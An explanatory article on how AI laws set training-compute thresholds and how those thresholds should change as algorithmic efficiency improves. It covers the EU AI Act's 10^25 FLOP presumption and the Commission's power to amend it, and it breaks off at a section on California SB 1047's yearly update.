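# Legal provisions for lowering AI training-compute thresholds as efficiency improves

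## Why would a law lower a compute threshold over time?

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which an AI model becomes subject to a legal duty, a legal presumption or a ban. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, contains one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained another at 10^26, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation, so the kind of model that had to exceed a threshold in one year can stay below it a few years later. Several laws and proposals therefore include a clause for changing the threshold. Whether officials should lower it depends on which models legislators want to cover.

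### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second is a different measure, the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take some 53,000 A100s at full rated speed, and real training runs fall short of that speed.

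Legislators have to decide which stages of training to count. The EU AI Act adds together pre-training (the main run, on a large and general dataset), the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning, which is later training on narrower material. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. Developers have since put much more work into the later stages, above all to make models reason at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI noted in a February 2026 newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that too little public data exists to work out how fast compute for those stages is growing. A law that left them out would probably miss more compute today than it would have in 2024.

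Training compute appeals to lawmakers mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so a law can impose duties before the model exists. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning the developer's trade secrets. Very large runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Compute also tracks capability, though only roughly. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and the errors it makes when predicting data it has not seen. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could barely add or subtract, and then arithmetic performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some narrow models may also be dangerous at low compute. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing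 Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give the example of software that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host. For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler treat a threshold as a first filter and rely on closer testing to determine which safeguards a model needs.

A law can use a compute threshold in one of three ways. Under Executive Order 14110, the threshold triggered duties. A company whose training run crossed 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (its learned values) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations as a rebuttable presumption. A general-purpose model above it is classed as a systemic-risk model, which carries the Act's strictest duties, unless its provider shows otherwise. Some pause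 proposals and draft treaties would ban anyone from training a model above a threshold.

The harm from an outdated compute threshold depends on its legal function. If a threshold that triggers reporting is too high, the government does not receive a report. If the threshold creates a presumption, the regulator may have another way to classify a model that falls below it. If the threshold for a ban is too high, a developer may lawfully build the model that the drafters wanted to prevent.

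### The arithmetic of a falling threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about the same training compute as gpt-oss-20b, a small open model the company released in 2025. But the newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A threshold measured in FLOP treats the two models alike.

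Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a run of C operations achieves what would have taken C × g^t operations at the start. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute. Legislators who want to go on covering every model at least as capable as the ones that T0 operations first produced must cover every run for which C × g^t is at least T0. Dividing both sides by g^t gives the threshold they need after t years:

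T(t) = T0 / g^t

If, for illustration, efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a threshold that starts at 10^25 operations should fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two, and about 3.7 × 10^23 after three, halving roughly every seven and a half months. If the threshold instead stays at 10^25, then after three years an efficient developer can stay under it with a model whose capability would originally have taken up to 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

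Tadepalli found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that published estimates of g differ by an order of magnitude. The newest estimate for training compute alone, in the Epoch AI post, is a best guess of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

This formula does not include the price of chips, although cheaper chips and better algorithms both make capable models cheaper to train. According to Heim and Pilz, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the standard ImageNet dataset cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from hardware, as the number of operations a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. The rest came from better algorithms, which halved the number of operations needed for the task every nine months. Only the algorithmic improvement changes the FLOP count that a law measures, while cheaper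 hardware lets more developers afford to reach a given count.

A constant g is itself a simplification, because some of the gain comes from better training data and can arrive in jumps. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A developer with access to a strong model could drop far below a threshold in a single step, which no smooth yearly rate would predict.

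Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for much larger models, a value of g measured on the biggest runs would be too high for smaller ones, and a threshold lowered at that rate would fall below the compute the capability in question requires. This is far from certain, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and everything above that is extrapolation.

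The formula also has no floor. At g = 3, a threshold of 10^25 would take a little over six years to fall to the amount that one A100 can perform in a year at its rated speed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

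### Two aims that move the number in opposite directions

A law would lower its compute threshold over time so that it always covers models above the same level of capability, which can be called the fixed-capability aim. For the most serious risks, *The Closing Window* argues that the threshold has to come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. The formula T0 / g^t expresses the fixed-capability aim in numbers.

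Legislators may instead want to cover only the most advanced models, whatever those models can do. A frontier-relative threshold of this kind does not depend on g and has to follow the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. A threshold of 10^25 that kept pace would reach 1.25 × 10^27 after three years. The fixed-capability threshold, with the illustrative g of 3, would by then be about 3,400 times lower. The gap could widen quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that, if the trend lasted until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as at the time of the report.

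A simple model from Heim and Pilz helps explain the reasons for both aims. When training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. They call this the access effect. The same investment also yields better performance, which they call the performance effect, so the developers who spend the most tend to stay ahead. In this model, a dangerous capability usually appears first in the largest runs and reaches smaller developers later, even if the leading company never releases its model. A legislator worried mainly about the later spread has reason to keep the threshold tied to a fixed capability level, while one who wants early warning of new capabilities can concentrate on the frontier.

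A fixed compute threshold becomes less suitable over time, whether it is meant to track a set level of capability or to cover only frontier models. It becomes too high for the first aim because models with the original capability can now be trained using less compute than the threshold. For the second aim it becomes too low, since more and more ordinary models are trained with compute above it. Whether an outdated threshold should be lowered or raised therefore depends on its aim.

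### The legal forms of an updating clause

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any training-compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. Drafters can choose from several mechanisms, which differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing.

| Legal form | What the clause does | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Update duty | Obliges an official body to revise the number, often only when some condition holds | The number stays, and the body may be in breach of its duty |
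| Update power | Permits an official body to revise the number | The number stays, lawfully |
| Duty to recommend | Obliges a body to propose changes that only the legislature can enact | The number stays |
| Periodic review | Obliges a body to examine the number at set intervals, without having to change it | The number stays, and the review is overdue |
| Automatic schedule | Writes future numbers, or a formula for them, into the law | The number changes anyway |
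| Capability-equivalence test | Covers any model as capable as those that a stated amount of compute produced at a reference date | Coverage keeps pace without a new number, provided somebody applies the test |

A periodic review is the weakest kind of update duty, because a body can complete the review without changing the threshold. Even a duty to revise may leave much to officials' judgement. If the law says they must act when a change is "necessary", they first have to decide whether it is. A clause can also combine forms, for example by giving an agency the power to change the threshold and requiring it to review the threshold every year. It also matters who can make the change. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold, while a body that can only recommend changes has to wait for legislators to pass an amendment.

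An automatic schedule avoids delay, but its drafters must commit to a value of g in advance, and any error compounds. Over three years, a threshold that began at 10^25 would fall to 1.25 × 10^24 if g were 2, the low end of the interval, and to 8 × 10^19 if g were 50, the high end. The first might still be a workable legal threshold, but a single A100 could reach the second in about three days.

A capability-equivalence test needs no forecast of g, because it compares the models themselves. It covers any model that matches the reference level, however little compute went into it. But nobody can measure capability properly until the model exists, so the law loses much of what made compute attractive, which is that a developer can calculate it before training. Heim and Koessler see the same trade-off in capability tests and effective compute generally, since both are better guides to risk than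 raw compute but much harder to measure.

Most updating clauses do not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. An agency told generally to keep a threshold in step with technology could, under the same clause, lower it because algorithms have improved or raise it because training runs have grown. Heim and Koessler write that the right direction "is not obvious". Besides rising efficiency, they want regulators to consider whether the models already covered have turned out to pose little risk, how much the rules burden smaller developers, and how well society can withstand attacks and failures.

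## What can the European Commission do to the EU AI Act's threshold, and what has it done?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law. It would do so through a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of a law and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, made up of member states' governments, objects. The legislators named better algorithms as one reason to use this power. In 2025, though, France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft act to change it.

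### How Article 51 classifies a model

The Act classifies general-purpose models by their capabilities and treats compute as evidence of those capabilities. Under Article 51(1), in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

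The number appears only in the second paragraph. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The legislators gave their reasons in recital 111, which is on the European Commission's website. (Recitals are explanatory statements before the articles of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but create no duties.) The recital says that training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force. Around the spring of 2025, the Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, put the price of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros.

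A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the requirement, or of learning that a model will meet it. According to recital 112 (in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition), this rule is especially relevant to the compute threshold because developers allocate compute for training runs in advance.

A model can be classified as having systemic risk without crossing the compute threshold. Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to notify the Commission if a model has high-impact capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A developer who trained one of the world's most capable models with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, would still have to notify.

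The threshold determines who bears the burden of proof. A provider whose model is above 10^25 must persuade the Commission that the model does not belong in the class, while below 10^25 there is no presumption and somebody has to show that the model's capabilities are high enough. A provider with an ambiguous test result has little reason to volunteer it. If better algorithms allow a capable model to be trained with less than 10^25, the model is not legally exempt, but the Commission has to find it and show that it belongs in the class.

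Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models classified as posing systemic risk cannot use that exemption, and they must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

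Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators in response to technological developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It must do so "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

The reference to thresholds in paragraph 1 is puzzling because that paragraph contains no number. The Commission seems to read the power broadly. It wrote in its questions and answers that it could adjust the threshold's value, introduce additional thresholds, or both. Presumably it could keep 10^25 and add a benchmark score that also triggers the presumption. It cannot make such changes through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how providers may meet their duties, because it has excluded the classification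 thresholds from the code.

### A duty with a condition attached

"Shall" expresses an obligation, and the legislators did not use it everywhere. The table compares Article 51(3) with three other clauses on delegated acts. Two of these three come from Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the regulation as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

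| Provision | What the Commission may change or add | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | The compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | "shall adopt", "when necessary" | None |
| Article 52(4) | The criteria for designating individual models | "is empowered to adopt" | None |
| Article 2(13), new in 2026 | Relief for high-risk products that other EU laws already cover | "shall adopt" | 2 August 2027 |
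| Article 30(2), amended in 2026 | Categories of AI system used when authorities register testing bodies | "is empowered to adopt" | None |

The best argument that the Commission has a duty is the contrast with Article 52(4). That clause, in the same chapter as Article 51, grants a power with no duty to use it. The legislators could have used the same wording in Article 51 if they had wanted to leave the threshold entirely to the Commission. Recital 111 also supports this view, stating that the threshold "should be adjusted over time".

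However, Article 51(3) sets no date, no interval for review and no test of when a change becomes necessary. Article 2(13), by contrast, imposes a firm duty. The Act is also stricter about its list of high-risk uses, such as those in recruitment or policing. In a set of frequently asked questions, the European Commission (2025) said it must review that list every year. It included the compute threshold among the things it can amend but mentioned no such obligation. In its earlier questions and answers, the Commission said only that it "may update the threshold". Recital 173, which explains in general terms why the Act delegates powers, likewise refers to adapting the framework "where necessary" (Mishcon de Reya's edition).

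On the most defensible reading, the Commission must amend the threshold once it no longer reflects the state of the art. But the Commission also first decides whether that has happened, and it controls the timing. A legal news item, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), notes that where a law sets no timing, the Commission may choose when to adopt such measures.

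The difference between this duty and a free discretion would matter mainly in court. The EU treaties let member states and the other EU institutions ask the Court of Justice to rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act. Such a claim is easy to state when the law sets a fixed deadline. Under Article 51(3), the claimant would first have to prove that an update had become necessary, a technical question on which judges would probably give the Commission wide latitude. The claim would be stronger if the Commission had itself concluded that the threshold was out of date. Winning the case would not establish what the new threshold should be, or whether it should be higher or lower.

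### Arguments for a lower and a higher number

The first argument for lowering the threshold rests on the words "algorithmic improvements". If the aim is to keep the threshold at a fixed level of capability, such improvements call for a lower number. Legislators who only wanted to keep pace with larger training runs would more naturally have mentioned their growth. In recital 111, they also asked for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A threshold is a poor predictor of these if an efficient developer can stay below it with an equally capable model.

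The clause's other example, "increased hardware efficiency", fits this argument less well, since better chips make operations cheaper without reducing the number needed to reach a given capability. It may even be a reason to raise the threshold, because developers use more operations when they are cheaper. Perhaps the drafters did not distinguish between the two kinds of progress.

The case for raising the threshold is based on the Act's definitions. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, and systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. On this reading, a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may no longer have high-impact capabilities by 2027, even if the model itself has not changed.

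The European Commission, which would draft the delegated act, has publicly adopted this frontier-relative reading. In its questions and answers, it said that updates are meant to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". It added that the set of systemic-risk models may change as the state of the art moves and as society adapts to increasingly advanced AI.

However, the definition refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models without giving a date, so someone who favoured a fixed level of capability could argue that the relevant record is the one that existed when the legislators chose 10^25. The Commission takes the phrase to mean the most advanced models "so far", which is the more natural reading, but the text does not require it. Someone could also object that a moving standard does not fit the purpose of the rules. One of the Commission's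 own examples of systemic risk is a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. Such a model becomes less dangerous only if defences improve, not because a rival releases a better model, and the size of the largest training run does not measure whether defences have improved.

The two readings give very different thresholds for December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force in August 2024. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate used earlier for illustration, a threshold that held capability constant would have fallen to about 8 × 10^23. A threshold that grew fivefold each year with the largest training runs would have risen to about 4 × 10^26, more than 500 times as high.

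The text alone somewhat favors reading Article 51(3) as a reason to raise the threshold, because it calls for thresholds that reflect the state of the art, and the definition ties the relevant capabilities to the best models. Algorithmic efficiency still matters under this reading. If one company trains the leading model with 10^27 operations and a more efficient rival matches it with 10^26, a threshold just under the largest run would miss the rival. To cover both, the Commission would have to set the threshold well below what the growth of training runs alone suggests, or add a benchmark that catches efficient models directly. Article 51(3) therefore allows the Commission to lower the threshold but does not require it to do so each time algorithms improve.

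### The delegated-act procedure

Under Article 97 (Chapter XI in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act), the Commission must consult experts designated by each member state before it adopts a delegated act. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act can enter into force sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

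The European Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act by objecting to it, but they cannot amend it, and it does not need their vote in favour. The Commission can therefore set a new threshold if neither institution objects, which is a lighter requirement than the full legislative procedure that produced the AI Act.

The Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The term then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the end.

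Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation would prevent further changes but leave in force any threshold the Commission had already changed. The 2026 amendments rewrote these paragraphs to add two delegated powers, with a separate five-year term from 27 July 2026, but kept the original term for the power over the compute threshold.

### Changing coverage one model at a time

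The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk without changing the compute threshold. Under Article 52(4), it can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, based on criteria in Annex XIII. According to recital 111, these include the quality or size of the training dataset, the number of business and end users, the model's kinds of input and output, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission's questions and answers also list evaluations of the model's capabilities. The Commission may also designate a model if it learns that the provider failed to submit a required notification.

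Designation is the Act's most direct way to cover efficiently trained models. A model that reaches the frontier with 10^24 operations falls outside the presumption, but the Commission can still designate it based on its capabilities. Designation therefore works as a capability-equivalence test, one of the legal forms in the earlier table. It also depends indirectly on the threshold, because the legislators described it in recital 111 as a tool for models equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". If the Commission raised the threshold, the comparison group would become more advanced and the standard for designation would probably rise too.

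A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed since the decision, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Coverage can also shrink if a provider successfully contests its model's classification. When notifying the Commission, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the requirement. The burden is on the provider, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, which leaves the model in the class. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines require a provider to base its case on the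 model's capabilities.

This rebuttal can partly substitute for a higher threshold. As frontier models improve, more of the models just above 10^25 FLOP will be much less capable than the frontier, and their providers can argue this. But under Article 52(2) providers make the argument when they notify the Commission, and only providers whose models the Commission has designated can request reassessment under Article 52(5). Article 52 therefore has no explicit procedure for removing the systemic-risk classification from a model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission and has since fallen behind. A higher threshold would help that provider.

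The Act's method of counting compute also partly offsets efficiency gains. Because the total includes the generation of synthetic data, a developer who trains a small model on a larger model's outputs must add the compute used to produce those outputs, although recital 111 does not expressly add the compute used to train the larger model. The guidelines go further for the basic class of general-purpose models. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a smaller or more efficient variant remains in that class if the larger model it came from met the test.

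The Commission sets the threshold, designates models, judges rebuttals and has exclusive competence to enforce model providers' duties. This makes the system flexible, because officials can correct for a bad threshold case by case. But if the Commission is slow to update the threshold, it may also be slow to designate models and judge rebuttals.

### The separate indicator at 10^23 operations

A second compute figure, separate from the one in Article 51, helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, without giving a number. To make this definition easier to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) introduced an indicator. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations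 to train it and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

It is much less decisive than the 10^25 figure. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the class even if its developer used 10^24 operations, while a model trained with less compute than the threshold still falls inside if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines.

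The Commission has already revised this figure once. It consulted the public between 22 April and 22 May 2025, and by 18 July it had raised the value it first proposed. Its original list of example models included several trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, which it later considered unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained them purely for research. The change needed no delegated act and gave Parliament and the Council no opportunity to object. The Commission has said it may change its approach again as technology and the market evolve, and may take benchmarks into account.

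The 10^23 figure also limits how far the 10^25 threshold could sensibly fall. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold that started at 10^25 in August 2024 and tracked a fixed level of capability would reach 10^23 in the autumn of 2028. The law would then presume systemic risk for practically every model that meets the indicator for being general-purpose, and the Act's distinction between ordinary and systemic-risk models would serve little purpose. This suggests that its drafters did not expect the threshold to keep falling indefinitely as efficiency improved.

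### How many models exceed 10^25

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, which identified 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 operations. It found another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. The list ends in mid-2025, so the current total is certainly higher. Epoch does not count separate versions of the same underlying model, and it includes models that may never reach the EU market, so its count is not quite the same as the number of models subject to duties under the Act.

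Most of the estimates are rough, because developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. It estimated many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when the researchers tried it on models whose compute they knew. In one test, the method put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

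Epoch's list also shows roughly how many models a higher threshold would have covered in mid-2025. It gives compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models. Thirteen of these are below 3 × 10^25, so tripling the threshold would have released about half of the 25 from the presumption. Only two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, have estimates above 10^26. The other eight models, which have no numerical estimate, include strong ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the actual number above 10^26 may have been larger.

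Two of the models closest to the threshold come from Mistral, a French company and the only EU developer on the list. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10^25 operations and Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10^25. Modest increases in the threshold would have put both models below it.

If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the number of models above it will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. A regulator who wants to cover every model above the 2024 level of capability should expect this growth, and would worry more about capable models that Epoch's count leaves out because they used too little training compute.

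### The dispute over the number, 2025–2026

In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Luca Bertuzzi of the regulatory news service MLex reported on 30 July 2025 that the Commission would tell member states about its plan to update the threshold at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September. He also reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 of the Act already contained such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted one that was easier to use or more clearly defined.

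The French and German governments wanted fewer duties for domestic firms, which is a reason to raise the threshold whichever of the two aims one prefers. Their position had little to do with algorithmic efficiency. Bertuzzi's report mentions no government that asked for a lower threshold.

The Commission also preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. As a result, the simplification became law without the threshold update, which was not adopted separately either. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and reduced paperwork for smaller companies. Parliament and the Council could have used it to write a new threshold into the Act, but in the Future of Life Institute's copy, its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving Articles 51 and 52 unchanged.

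By February 2026, the Commission had drawn up a list of priorities for that year's measures implementing the Act, which MLex obtained. The LexisNexis headline on the story placed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models to a list of "de-prioritised" items. It was uncertain whether this meant that the Commission would not adopt them in 2026. The Commission can still designate models under the Act's existing Annex XIII criteria, but it had given lower priority to further work on designation, the tool best suited to efficient models below the threshold.

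Two months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged it to make one. He expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months and traced that figure to the technology of late 2023. He also pointed to a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, and changing the threshold mid-project can change which duties apply to the finished model. This is a stronger objection to lowering the threshold than to raising it, because lowering it would impose new duties on companies that had planned to stay below it.

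The Act's rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Since then the Commission has been able to enforce the strictest duties, and the threshold for presuming systemic risk is still the original 10^25. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it current. It is unclear whether a list exists yet, or whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold.

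## How would California's vetoed SB 1047 have updated its threshold?

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required a state agency to revise its compute threshold every year, whereas the EU AI Act sets no deadline for revision. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Early versions covered any model expected to match a 2024 level of performance, so coverage would have adjusted automatically as algorithms became more efficient. The final version let the agency change the number of operations but added a minimum training cost that it could not change. The agency could therefore have raised the threshold freely but might have been unable to lower it.

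Most of the bill's duties depended on the definition of a "covered model". Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model.

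### The performance test in the early versions

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on February 7. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations "in 2024" and also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. A model that fell short on one particular benchmark would still have been covered if its general capability was similar.

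The words "in 2024" caused a problem. Read literally, they limited the 10^26 threshold to models trained in that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, explains that the drafters had meant to take them out. The California Legislature's text of April 8 removed them from the first criterion but kept them in the second, where they were essential. A model was now covered if it met either criterion:

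- Its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it.
- Its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks of general performance.

The second criterion is a capability-equivalence test with its reference level fixed in 2024. In the notation used earlier, a run of C operations meets the criterion after t years if C × g^t is at least 10^26. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of about 1.1 × 10^25 operations would meet it after two years and one of 3.7 × 10^24 after three. Coverage would have adjusted to the actual rate of efficiency growth, whether faster or slower than expected, and no official would have had to calculate or publish these numbers.

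The April wording also partly addressed a common problem with capability tests, that nobody can test a model before it exists. It relied on the performance that could reasonably be expected from the planned amount of compute, which a developer could estimate from scaling laws and its own smaller experiments. But the text did not specify whether the estimate should reflect the developer's own methods or those typical of the industry. A company with an unusually efficient secret method might have argued that nobody would expect such a small run to match the 2024 level.

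The reference level was also uncertain. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). Developers would therefore have had to compare their plans with a model that perhaps nobody had built, extrapolating its scores from those of smaller models. As models approached perfect scores on the 2024 benchmarks, those benchmarks would also have become less useful for telling whether a new model was similar to the reference or far better.

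A test like this covers more models as training becomes cheaper, including some that have turned out to be harmless. An early version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dated April 16, dealt with this by letting developers claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the duties. One way to qualify was to show that the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another exempt model and would have no greater general capability. As developers properly established that more models were safe, developers of weaker models could have relied on those results.

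### Why a cost floor replaced it

On June 5, 2024, the California Legislature published a version of the bill without the performance test. A model was now covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud compute. An efficient model trained with fewer operations was no longer covered, however capable it was. The committee then removed the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that developers could not establish that a model was safe before training it. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that assumed all models above a certain amount of compute were risky.

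| Version (2024) | Conditions for covering a newly trained model | Who could change the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar expected performance | The legislature |
| April 8 | More than 10^26 operations, or expected performance at least equal to that of a 2024 model above 10^26 | The legislature |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | The legislature |
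| July 3 | As on June 5 until 2027, then a number set by regulation and a cost above $100 million | A new Frontier Model Division, for operations only |
| Final | As on July 3 | The Government Operations Agency, for operations only, with a board's approval |

Wiener wanted the cost floor to reassure startups. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, adding that he wanted the bill to be "light touch". In a July 1 letter published by the website Safe Secure AI (2024), he wrote that he had added the $100 million requirement to avoid accidentally covering startups. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) had reported on June 7 that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs were stepping up their campaign against the bill.

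The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the change "The Big Flip". He argued that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stricter, because $100 million would buy more operations each year and each operation would yield more capability. He still expected little practical harm, because leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a training run and so would remain covered. A developer that spent less would usually be building a weaker model than theirs, and could probably have claimed the exemption under the earlier text anyway.

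His argument is persuasive while the most dangerous models are also the most expensive. It is weaker once smaller developers can reach a capability that was dangerous when the leading companies first had it and still is. A legislator with the fixed-capability aim would worry most about those smaller developers, which the cost floor was designed to exempt.

The $100 million floor did not satisfy the bill's opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that it was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it. As support, the firm noted that many startups had raised well over $100 million to train their models. But the bill measured the cost of one training run, not a startup's total funding.

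The letter also compared the bill to 1990s export controls on what were then supercomputers, which would now apply to smartphones. This is a valid objection to a fixed number of operations but not to the cost floor, since a computation that a smartphone could perform would never cost $100 million.

### The yearly update

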